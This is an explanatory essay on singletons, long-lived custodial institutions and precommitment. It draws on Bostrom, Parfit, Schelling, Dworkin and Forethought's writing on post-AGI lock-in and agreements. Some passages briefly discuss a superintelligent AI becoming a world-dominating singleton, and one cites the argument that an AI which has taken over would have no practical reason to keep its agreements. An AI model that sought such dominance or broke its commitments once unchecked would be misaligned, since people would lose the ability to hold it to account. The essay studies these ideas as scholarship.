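# Singletons and long-lived custodial institutions as enforcers of long-term commitments

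## What a singleton is and why distant promises need an enforcer

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough that no rival or rebel can displace it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning, and most of the writing on it concerns arms races, space and the long-run course of evolution. The idea also bears on the more ordinary problem of how people can guarantee what will happen long after their death. Suppose a landowner in 2026 wants a forest left uncut until 2326. She can write down her wish and leave the land to people who share it. But those people will die too, and about ten generations will follow them, each able to sell the timber.

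A commitment is a promise about future conduct that should hold even if the party who gave it comes to prefer something else. A woodland owner who promises not to fell her trees may back that commitment with a precommitment, a step she takes now to remove or penalise a choice that could tempt her later. For example, she could sell the felling rights to a conservation charity. She would then have no right to cut the trees, even if she later wanted the timber money.

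People need such devices because of time inconsistency, which means preferring one plan in advance and another when the time comes to act. Laibson (2015) models a person who counts every payoff after today at a fixed fraction of its value. Suppose the fraction is one half, and a chore takes 6 units of effort on Tuesday and brings a reward worth 10 on Wednesday. On Monday both are in the future, so the person weighs an effort of 3 against a reward of 5 and plans to do the chore. On Tuesday the effort counts in full but the reward still counts half, so the person weighs 6 against 5 and puts the chore off.

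Unlike the chore, the forest plan can fail without anyone being inconsistent, because the landowner's great-grandchildren never held it. To last three centuries, a commitment has to survive new people taking over as well as people changing their minds, and the first is probably the greater difficulty.

Distant promises therefore need an enforcer, something that checks whether a party keeps a commitment and prevents or penalizes breach. Small enforcers are common. *Commodifying Commitment* (Ayres, 2006) gives the examples of swear jars and weight-loss bets between friends. The usual large enforcer is the state. *Bound* (Emens, 2025) gives the standard legal definition of a contract as a promise that the state will enforce, but adds that most contracts never reach a court and that people also write formal agreements outside the law. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1996) likewise describes contract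 enforcement as a basic function of capitalist governments, but allows that contracts can be enforced by other means.

Whatever its form, an enforcer of the landowner's promise has five tasks:

1. Record the terms, clearly enough that a reader in 2326 can tell whether clearing diseased trees counts as felling.
2. Observe conduct, which here means noticing when someone cuts.
3. Judge whether what happened was a breach.
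4. Impose a cost that outweighs the price of the timber, or physically stop the saws.
5. Survive for the whole term with its purpose intact.

A working state manages the first four fairly well for contracts of ordinary length, but the fifth is much harder. A legislature that upholds the landowner's deed in 2030 can abolish that whole class of deed in 2130, and no higher authority will overrule it. Private bodies have a similar problem. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, institutions today can delegate tasks only to humans, whose goals often differ from those of the people delegating. One could appoint a second body to watch the first and a third to watch the second, but each would have the same weakness. A singleton would end the series because, by definition, nothing could remove it.

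### Bostrom's definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) takes its term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The note appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006 and grew out of informal remarks he published in 2002. In Bostrom's definition, the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

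Whether a government counts as a singleton depends heavily on what "domain" means. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to threaten it. The universe could also contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Taken literally, the first power may be one that no agency could have. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, although the agency may be able to delay it. If every possible agency faces such a threat, nothing satisfies Bostrom's definition as worded. This seems to be a problem only with the wording, since an enforcer that could hold off every threat for a million years would still meet the landowner's needs.

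Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine could also be one if nothing else were powerful enough to thwart its plans, and so could a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Two other forms have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same basic values, and Bostrom counts the values together with everyone who holds them as a single agency. In the other, a moral code that tells its followers to favour each other spreads until everybody follows it. Once enough people have adopted the code, and provided that they can detect cheats, outsiders do better by joining, so the code enforces itself.

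This is why Bostrom treats the concept as broader than world government, which is only one type of singleton. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". A singleton could still contain a wide variety of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could set its goals. *Singleton*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy one on coming to power.

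In the passage of his note most relevant to promises about the future, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could act merely as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security or carrying out a few other minimal tasks of government. He warns against assuming that it would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their powers. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched something similar, a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it. Such a superintelligence might vanish before the landowner's 300 years were up, unless it counted them among its reasons to stay.

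### The problems a singleton could solve

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but the combined result is one that all of them would have wanted to avoid. He lists four such problems that may be unsolvable while many independent agencies remain at the top level, which other writers call a multipolar world.

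Bostrom's first problem is arms races, which can end in enormous destruction or extinction, especially with future weapons, and which waste resources even when no war follows. The second is a race to colonise space, in which competitors would use up resources they might otherwise have shared, an argument Bostrom bases on a model by the economist Robin Hanson. The third is extreme inequality, where one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or seize vast resources. The winner might well become a singleton itself. Bostrom claims that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally, so solving this problem depends largely on when the singleton forms.

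The fourth problem is evolution, which Bostrom (2004) discusses more fully in an earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. The paper imagines minds running on computers that contract out their arithmetic, then their language, then their decisions, to specialised modules, because specialists are cheaper. Minds that don't do this are outcompeted. The result may be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, consciousness survives, but drudgery displaces play, friendship and art. Bostrom does not claim that either is the likely course, but argues that if one of them is, somebody will have to change what evolution rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind worth preserving.

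If a single country passed such a tax, it would grow more slowly than its untaxed neighbours, and the selection it had suppressed at home would reappear between countries. In the long run it would either become insignificant or repeal the tax, and its leaders might repeal it early if they foresaw this. Only an agency without competitors avoids this pressure, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

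The same reasoning applies to burdensome promises, although Bostrom does not extend it to them. Keeping a commitment usually means giving something up. Preserving one forest is a trivial sacrifice, but a society that set aside half its land for three centuries to honour its founders' wishes would be at a disadvantage against neighbours who had promised nothing. If competition is fierce enough, the societies that keep such promises dwindle without anyone breaking a promise. An agency above all the competitors could prevent this by holding them all to terms that none could keep alone without falling behind, which an enforcer inside one society cannot do. This argument deserves more weight when the promises are more burdensome and the competition is fiercer, and little weight for modest commitments in a fairly peaceful world.

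The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* summarise an argument from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about a "wise singleton", meaning one that is patient, alert to existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. Such a singleton could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with only human-level intelligence. Patience and freedom from opposition would make up for its modest abilities, and an enforcer of 300-year promises would need the same two traits. Bostrom also describes disadvantages of singletons, the gravest being that if one goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

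### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He describes the question as open but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not". He doesn't give a numerical probability or a date.

His main evidence is that humans have organised at ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. If it continued, this trend would lead to a single agency at the top. He also suggests several ways a singleton could form. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence could make central control easier. A single agency might gain a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and stop others from catching up. Public support could also grow as coordination problems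 worsen, perhaps after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. However, he notes that cryptography could frustrate singletons that depend on strong central control, and that people might mount "enlightened resistance" if they judge the drawbacks too great.

The trend from bands to states shows that larger political units can form, but not that growth will continue until only one remains. The last step also differs in kind from the earlier ones, because it removes the outside competitors against whom the earlier units organised. Bostrom's two examples of limited world government do not come close to meeting his definition. Members left the League of Nations, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto United Nations action against itself. The argument from a technological lead does not rely on the trend and is probably stronger,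 but it depends on forecasts of how large and lasting such a lead could be.

Finally, Bostrom suggests that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. This stability is what makes a singleton attractive to the landowner, but achieving it might require surveillance and mind control.

### From coordination to keeping promises

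Bostrom's 2005 note is about coordination among agencies. It does not discuss people who want someone to hold them or their heirs to a promise, so using a singleton to enforce individuals' precommitments extends his idea. The second power he describes makes this possible, since an agency that controls taxation and territory could certainly protect one forest, but he does not argue that a singleton would or should do so.

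A singleton, as defined, also does only part of the fifth task. It survives because nothing can displace it, but its two powers don't keep its purposes fixed. A democratic world republic could satisfy the definition and still vote in 2150 to fell the trees. In a civilisation united by common values, everyone's values could drift together, leaving nobody outside to object. The landowner needs an agency that nothing can remove and that keeps caring about her deed, and Bostrom's definition requires only the first of these properties.

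Earlier and related writings come close to this extension but don't make it. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom imagines a general war for resources among advanced minds, some of which might be able to "commit themselves permanently" to an alliance and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and alter their motives. Rival coalitions would bid for allies. No member of the winning alliance could defect after the victory, so its weaker members would be permanently safe. The alliance could enforce basic laws on its members, which would in effect make it a singleton. This reverses the dependence, because binding commitments come first and produce the singleton. Minds that could bind themselves so reliably would have less need of an outside enforcer for their other promises.

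Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed the Sysop Scenario, named after the system operator who administers a computer network. One AI would serve as the underlying operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. He reached the idea by imagining that each new superintelligence instead founded its own independent territory. With enough founders, he argued, one would eventually be an aggressor who conquers everyone not yet behind strong defences, or a tyrant who tortures the inhabitants of a territory behind impregnable defences.

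The Sysop would prevent both while staying out of sight. A person could do anything with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he would get the equivalent of an error message. Yudkowsky also has the Sysop offer each living person a six-billionth share of the Solar System and suggests tracking property rights from then on. A system that tracks ownership already has much of what it would need to track promises. Yet he gives the Sysop no duty to hold people to their word, and he expects individual volition to be the dominant force in such a world. The landowner's case is hard because her volition in 2026 conflicts with that of whoever owns the forest in 2200.

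Fiction offers an example of an enforcer for individual precommitments. In a discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay *Devil's Offers*, a reader named James cited the "Werewolf Contracts" in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, under which a person appoints a guardian who may use force to keep her from addictions and other changes to her own mind. The guardian is a private appointee and does not need to rule the world. Another reader asked how this differed from imposing the restrictions on oneself. The reply was that nobody can list in advance the right restriction for every possible future, whereas a guardian can decide after seeing which future arrives. A third reader objected that the person could cancel the contract whenever she chose, so it would protect her from very little.

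The nearest scholarly statement, Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), also does without a singleton. It suggests that people could engineer AIs to enforce permanent treaties, constitutions and laws. Separately, it lists "stable adoption of promises and commitments" among the benefits of technology for altering minds. The treaty enforcers could serve two rivals who distrust each other, with no supreme power over both. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which decision-makers give an AGI (an artificial general intelligence, able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) the goal of enforcing a constitution and then the power to do so.

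The enforcer's own promises also need something to back them. *Agreements*, a post to an early mailing list on AI, complained that the proposals for a benevolent AI at the time apparently "don't talk about keeping commitments". It argued that an AI that has taken over no longer has a practical reason to keep its agreements, because nobody can make it suffer for breaking them, and that it will be a much better lawyer than the people who drafted the terms. The point holds for any singleton, human or artificial. Its promise to guard the forest until 2326 is itself a commitment about the distant future, backed only by whatever the singleton happens to want.

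### Custodial institutions

Most people who have tried to bind the distant future have used custodial institutions, which are far weaker than a singleton. A custodial institution is an organisation charged with keeping terms, assets or people on behalf of others over a long period. Examples include trusts, endowments and the bodies that administer treaties. Such an institution can do its work without dominating anyone.

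Of the five tasks, a board of trustees for the forest could do two itself, keeping the deed and walking the boundary. If someone started cutting down trees, the trustees would need a court to judge the breach and the state to impose the penalty. The board's survival would also depend on a legal order it doesn't control, and a hostile government could dissolve it quickly. A singleton could do all five tasks without depending on anyone. The trustees' dependence is useful, though, because it lets a court dismiss them if they start selling timber for themselves, and there would be no such safeguard against a singleton.

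The two could also work together. An unobtrusive singleton might leave the forest to ordinary trustees and courts, and act only to stop later governments from abolishing the trust. In most years, it would have no visible part in keeping the landowner's promise.

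## Holding a person to a promise made to a later self

The landowner's heirs never agreed to her plan for the forest. There is far more evidence on a simpler case, in which a person makes a plan for herself and expects that she will later want to break it.

### Why people ask to be bound

Economists usually explain the wish to be bound by present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), Robert Strotz showed that a person who discounts the future at anything but a constant rate will tend to abandon her own plans as their dates arrive. She can cope by precommitting, or by making only those plans that she expects to follow. Laibson's model of the person who puts off a chore goes back to his *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). On any given day, the person values a course of action at

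u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is today's payoff, u₁ is tomorrow's, δ measures ordinary patience, and β is an extra discount on everything after today. If β equals 1, she is consistent. If it is lower, her plans can reverse.

With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, she values doing the chore at 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 on Monday but at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 on Tuesday. Skipping it is worth 0 on either day.

Now suppose she has arranged to pay a penalty the moment she skips. Any penalty above 1 makes skipping worse than −1, so she does the chore. If the penalty fell due on Wednesday, she would halve it along with everything else, so it would have to exceed 2. She never pays in either case, because she does the chore. The threat therefore restores a plan that is worth 2 as seen from Monday, and she has good reason to want it then, provided she can foresee how she will feel on Tuesday.

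Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives the example of a hotel guest who knows he will want to watch the late movie and would pay extra for a room with the television disconnected. Schelling distinguishes this from ordinary changes of taste. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer tries to predict what she will want in winter so that she can choose accordingly, while the hotel guest wants to stop himself from acting on the preference he predicts.

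The usual example of binding oneself is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) defined binding oneself as making one decision now to raise the chance of carrying out another later, by setting something in motion in the outside world. Ulysses' ropes meet this definition, unlike a private resolution. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) separates people's reasons for precommitting from the devices they use, and notes that the same thing can be both. For example, people bind themselves against their own anger, but they also work themselves into anger to get their way.

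### The nobleman and his wife

A rope can hold someone to a decision for an afternoon, but a promise that has to last for years usually needs another person to enforce it. The best-known example comes from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self.

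The wife is the custodian here, and her role takes little effort. She doesn't have to watch or punish her husband, because the document stays in force as long as she withholds her consent. But the arrangement depends entirely on her, and it may fail if she dies or comes to share his new opinions.

In middle age the husband changes his mind and tells his wife that he releases her from the promise. Ordinarily the recipient of a promise can waive it if he is of sound mind. Parfit contrasts this case with that of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's later pleas because addiction clouds his judgement, but the husband is thinking clearly. So if the wife is still bound, the man releasing her must in some sense be a different person from the man to whom she made the promise.

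Parfit's account of personal identity supplies that sense. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival over time consists in links of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. A nation survives in a similar way, and historians may divide its history into medieval and modern periods without asking at what instant one country replaced another. If the links between the young idealist and the middle-aged landlord are weak enough, the wife may reasonably think that she owes her promise to a man who is gone, much as one might owe a dead friend a promise to look after his children.

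The same view also weakens promises. Someone can promise to help you and all your later selves, and no change in you will undo that promise. But if she adds that all *her* later selves will help you, you might well reply that she can speak only for her present self.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) uses this asymmetry to criticize the example. The estates will belong to the later self, so the young man is signing away another self's inheritance, which the Complex View gives him no right to do. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, and her later self may not be bound by what her younger self said. Beck also argues that if the husband's change of heart amounts to a death, she is now his widow and no longer has any say under a document that requires his wife's consent.

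The widowhood point is partly a joke, but the inheritance point is serious. If the links between the husband's younger and older selves are weak enough for his wife to disregard his release, they also seem weak enough for him to disregard his younger self's gift. Beck also points out that a man who loses his socialism keeps most of his memories and many of his projects, so he presumably keeps some right to release her. The theory of successive selves therefore explains why the wife feels torn, but it doesn't show that she should refuse.

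A more ordinary way to protect the gift would have been for the young man to promise the land to the peasants themselves. They would then have had the right to release him, but would have been very unlikely to use it. Such a promise is an agreement between separate parties, which is a different kind of commitment and generally easier to enforce.

### Why courts leave such promises alone

No court would have held the nobleman to a promise he had made only to himself. Schelling explains that, in law, a promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to himself can release himself whenever he likes, so the promise does not bind him.

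As he described America in 1982, a person could not make a binding contract with a weight-loss camp to keep her there after she asked to leave, or write a will that she could not change. Dr Jekyll could ask for a locked room, but the staff had to open the door when Mr Hyde asked to come out. People who wanted discipline could get it indirectly by joining the army, which has its own interest in keeping recruits. Otherwise, the main legal protection was delay, such as a waiting period for a marriage licence, which helps only against moods that pass quickly.

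Schelling then imagined how a state might enforce such promises. A person could grant the police a permanent warrant to search her home for cigarettes, or appoint a guardian with power over her car keys and bank account. She could also sign a contract that gave her no power to release the other party. Enforcement would be difficult because most vows give nobody else a reason to check on them. A lender will chase a debt, whereas no one else loses anything if a man skips his twenty push-ups before breakfast. The state could pay informers, but Schelling disliked this because it would make a private resolution resemble criminal law.

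He saw greater dangers too. Mr Hyde might get to the registry first and bind Dr Jekyll to keep the liquor cabinet full. A smoker who had sworn off tobacco might learn that she was dying of something else and no longer have a reason to abstain. He worried most that other people would extract "voluntary" vows. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman probation for welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation, and he asks who would believe that a renunciation of divorce was voluntary if the form came with the marriage licence.

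His conclusion was tentative. He favoured careful experiments over many years and thought the dangers smallest when the government was not the enforcer. A singleton would be the most extreme case of the government enforcement that worried him. If it offered to enforce any vow permanently, an employer or a spouse could demand one, and the person who gave in could not escape it by moving to another jurisdiction.

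### What happens when people do bind themselves

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin report the best-known trial of a commitment device. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank, which then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or amount they had set. The account paid no extra interest, so its only added attraction was the lock. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) signed up. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were especially likely to do so.

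After a year, the average balance in the group that received the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. That group includes the people who turned the account down, so the researchers were not just comparing keen savers with everyone else. But nearly three quarters refused, so the trial gives little support to imposing such locks on people who haven't asked for them.

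Casino self-exclusion has much longer terms. Missouri let gamblers ban themselves from its casinos for life, and anyone who broke the ban could be charged with trespassing. For *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues interviewed 113 people between four and ten years after they had signed. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems. But half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded at least once, and the researchers concluded that enrolling had probably helped people more than enforcement had. There was no control group, and people who sign at their lowest point often improve anyway. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that a commitment is only as good as its enforcer, since these people seem to have done fairly well despite unreliable enforcement.

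In psychiatry, a patient can write an advance directive while well, stating how she wants doctors to treat her in a crisis. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission Among People With Mental Illness*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 394 French patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder to either usual care or an offer of help writing a directive. The helpers had lived with mental illness themselves. Within a year, hospitals had compulsorily admitted 27.0% of those offered help and 39.9% of the others.

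This is a large effect, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the document from that of contact with the person who helped write it. It also did not test the harder proposal Schelling discussed, in which a patient authorises a psychiatrist to confine her later even if she refuses. Fewer patients were hospitalised against their will, so the directives may have worked largely by preventing conflicts between patients' earlier and later wishes. An enforcer is needed when such conflicts still occur.

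### The price of holding firm

A commitment device strong enough to stop a lapse may also stop a sensible change of plan. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bond and Sigurdsson (2018) analyse this problem for a saver who wants protection from her own future overspending but also room to respond to changing needs.

Suppose that on one Tuesday in five the person has a fever, which raises the burden of the chore from 6 to 14. Even on Monday she would not want to do the chore with a fever, since 0.5 × (10 − 14) = −2. The table shows how she values each available arrangement on Monday.

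| Arrangement | Ordinary Tuesday | Tuesday with a fever | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0 (skips) | 0 (skips) | 0 |
| Someone forces her to do the chore | 2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| Penalty of 2 for skipping | 2 | −1 (skips and pays) | 1.4 |
| Penalty of 2, waived for a real fever | 2 | 0 (skips) | 1.6 |

Compulsion is better than nothing, but a moderate penalty is better still because it lets her pay to skip the chore when it has become a mistake. A bigger penalty would prevent more lapses. If the chore cost her 8 on some Tuesdays and she still wanted it done, only a penalty above 3 would make her do it. But she would then have to pay that larger penalty whenever she skipped the chore because of a fever.

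The last row is the best, but it needs someone who can tell whether her fever is real, and on Tuesday she has every reason to fake one. The Philippine bank dealt with this by releasing the money early only if the client could document a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Such a list works for a savings account because most of the emergencies are familiar. Schelling's examples are harder to foresee, such as somebody inventing harmless tobacco, or a man urgently needing to see his children after asking never to see them again. The landowner would have to write her list in 2026 for emergencies in 2300, so she would probably do better to choose a judge instead.

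### Whether the earlier or the later will should count

An enforcer who holds a person to a plan acts for the earlier self who made it and against the later self who objects. Schelling begins his lecture with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab pleads with them to stop. Almost everybody agrees that the sailors did right. Schelling first thought so too, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he noticed that he was in no danger of being burned when he said this. People are usually comfortable when they make such plans, and also when they write about the subject.

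He comes to doubt that only one of the selves is real. Both may be, in which case the enforcer has to divide benefits between two parties with opposite needs. The force of the device doesn't answer the question either. *Rational self-commitment* (2007) observes that if ropes keep Ulysses on course, his earlier decision plays a negligible part in justifying what he does afterwards. The ropes make him comply whether or not that decision was a good one.

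Ronald Dworkin gives the fullest defence of the earlier self's wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He considers Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems happy leafing through mystery novels out of order and eating peanut butter sandwiches. Suppose that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any serious illness she might develop once demented, and that she now has a treatable one. Dworkin argues that her doctors should follow the document, on a principle he calls precedent autonomy.

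He separates the pleasures of an experience from critical interests, his term for a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole good. He argues that people have a right to shape their lives by these convictions. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form or revise a view of her whole life, so he thinks the last view she formed while competent should still be followed.

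In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser replied that many people take life as it comes and have no settled conception of its overall shape for a directive to protect. Those who do sign one often know very little about what dementia will be like for them, and nothing ensures that anyone has explained it, as a doctor must before an operation. While healthy, Margo could have changed her mind on learning more, but she no longer can. She now appears glad to be alive, and Dresser thinks the state should protect her from a choice that has turned out to harm her.

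Dresser seems right about directives that would kill a contented patient, because the harm from a misinformed signature is so great and nobody can undo it. Dworkin's principle is more persuasive for smaller matters, such as which relative should manage Margo's money. But even if one accepts it in full, it doesn't help the young nobleman, because it gives authority to the *latest competent* decision, and the middle-aged landlord is competent. Elster once suggested another test, which Schelling reports in a note. Typically one self plans ahead while the other is absorbed in the present, and the one that plans ahead might be the authentic one. The landlord passes that test too, since he has presumably thought hard about his estates.

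An enforcer therefore has good reason to follow a person's earlier will when she predicted a specific failure of judgement, the failure has arrived and will pass, and she can reconsider afterwards. Ulysses, Ahab and many psychiatric patients fit this description. A considered change of conviction is different. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) mentions an employee who has agreed not to disparage her employer and so is barred from sharing views she later comes to hold deeply. The employer has a claim against her if he paid for her silence, but if she had promised only herself, it's hard to see why anybody should stop her from speaking.

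### A gap of centuries

The landowner who wants her forest uncut until 2326 has a weaker claim than the nobleman, because he proposed to bind someone who would have his own body and many of his own memories. Parfit remarks that most people do not think their children are bound by their commitments, although he finds it intelligible to believe that commitments pass down the generations. Dworkin's principle also counts against her, because it protects a person's right to shape her own life, and by 2200 the lives in question belong to other people, all of whom can judge for themselves. Dresser's worry about ignorance is stronger here too, since the landowner knows even less about the twenty-third century than a healthy woman knows about dementia.

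For a long time, writers usually treated a society's commitments like those of one large person. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza's comparison between Ulysses and kings who tell their judges to enforce the established laws even against the king's own orders. On this view, a constitution binds a people as the rope bound Ulysses. Elster had taken the comparison seriously in 1979 but later came to doubt it, partly because of the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his former view. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

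Over centuries, Seip's remark becomes almost literally true, because the people who imposed the rule are dead and it can restrain only others. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people living now. In individual cases, the person bound can later say whether the binding helped. In Spinoza's telling, Ulysses thanked his crew. Such thanks may prove less than one would like, as Schelling found with Ahab, but they are some evidence that the binding served the person bound. That evidence is unavailable for the landowner, who cannot be alive in 2326 to say that she is glad.

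Two arguments for her remain. The first is that she owned the land and could have felled the trees herself, so heirs who receive it on conditions are arguably no worse off than if she had sold it. This works for one forest but works badly if most owners do the same, because later generations would then live with restrictions on nearly everything and no say in any of them. The second, stronger argument concerns people other than the heirs. Someone who lives beside the forest in 2290 may want it standing, and a current owner who felled it for the money would then harm that neighbour, much as someone who smokes in a crowded room harms the others there. An enforcer can protect the neighbour without giving the original owner's wishes any special authority. It would enforce the deed for the sake of people alive at the time, and that justification would end if they no longer cared about the forest.

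### Changing the person instead

So far, the later self has remained free to want something else. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that technology may one day let people choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, which would remove the disagreement between the earlier and later selves. This would be easiest for digital people, minds that run as software, because an engineer who understood the code well enough could edit it. Sufficiently advanced neuroscience might eventually make the same possible for biological brains.

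A religious zealot could then make himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. A political loyalist might make her preference for her party irrevocable to prove her devotion. Some preferences would last even if they could be reversed. A person who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no motive to undo the change.

The young nobleman could have used such a technique to make his socialism permanent. He would then have needed neither the document nor his wife's promise, because he would not have become reluctant twenty years later. The method also partly avoids Beck's objection, because a man whose ideals never change stays closely linked to his younger self. It cures time inconsistency more thoroughly than any penalty, since a person whose β is set to 1 does the chore without needing one.

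But the landlord might have complained because he had learned something, such as that the estate would collapse if he split it up, or that the peasants wanted something else. If an outside custodian enforces the promise, the dissatisfied later self can still argue, and a sensible custodian can listen. If the person has instead fixed the preference itself, he may hear the same facts and feel no wish to act on them. He would have to build into his character in advance the kind of exceptions that the bank wrote into its accounts. Editing a tendency, such as impatience, therefore seems much safer than editing a conclusion, such as loyalty to a party, because a patient person can still find out that she was wrong.

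Schelling's fear of coerced vows applies even more strongly here. Forethought suggests that people might face strong social pressure to give themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever views their community condemns. Someone who signs a vow under pressure keeps her own opinion of it and may escape when the pressure lifts, but someone pressured into altering her convictions will defend them sincerely and confidently tell any outsider who asks that she consented.

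Self-modification also binds only the person who undergoes it. The landowner could make herself love the forest forever and still leave it to a granddaughter who prefers money. Changing her own preferences would solve her problem only if she lived and kept the land for the full 300 years, or if she could also choose her heirs' preferences. Forethought considers both possible after AGI, and it worries most about people who fix their values and then hold power for a very long time.

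## Agreements about a distant future and the ways to enforce them

The landowner will be long dead if her heirs fell the forest in 2200, but states and companies can last long enough to enforce their agreements against each other. Given enough time, though, the injured party may become too weak to retaliate.

### Deals that have to come early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers agreements that people might make before an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI. Forethought argues that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, in reply to the common view that people should put off such large decisions until they know more. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning damage, but only if they agree to it before lightning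 strikes.

The paper describes three kinds of deal. In one, a deal about shares, the parties agree in advance how to divide resources that one of them might otherwise win outright. For example, the United States and China could fix a division of future resources while neither knows which will come out ahead.

In a deal about size, the payments depend on how much there will be to own. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units of wealth if private buyers can acquire stars or sunlight by some date, and 10 units if they can't. The two outcomes are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, so the gamble is worth 55 to her. Bob is more cautious and would swap it for a certain 31.6. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 in the rich outcome and that she will pay him 8 in the poor one. Her average rises to 66. Bob now has a gamble between 70 and 18, which is worth a certain 35.5 to him.

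The outcome of a deal about moral stakes depends on the answer to a moral or theoretical question. Ava and Ben each have 50 units. Ava sees a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is right, in which case each unit can do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care either way. He promises her all 50 of his units if people come to accept the theory, and she promises him 6 of hers if they don't. The expected good from Ava's resources, by her own measure, rises from 545 to about 1,040, while Ben's average holding rises from 50 to 50.4. Even in a large market, though, Ava could multiply her resources only about tenfold in an outcome with a one-in-ten chance, however much she thinks is at stake.

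The parties in these examples gain from the trade even if they agree about the odds, because they value resources differently in different outcomes or because they dislike risk. Once everyone knows the outcome, the winner has nothing to gain from the trade.

### Splitting the future between two great powers

Forethought gives a numerical example of the great-power case. In the example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources now. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and each is equally likely to do so. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1.

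Both powers value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. In base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so a gamble with even odds of each is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If the powers agreed to split everything equally, each would get 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

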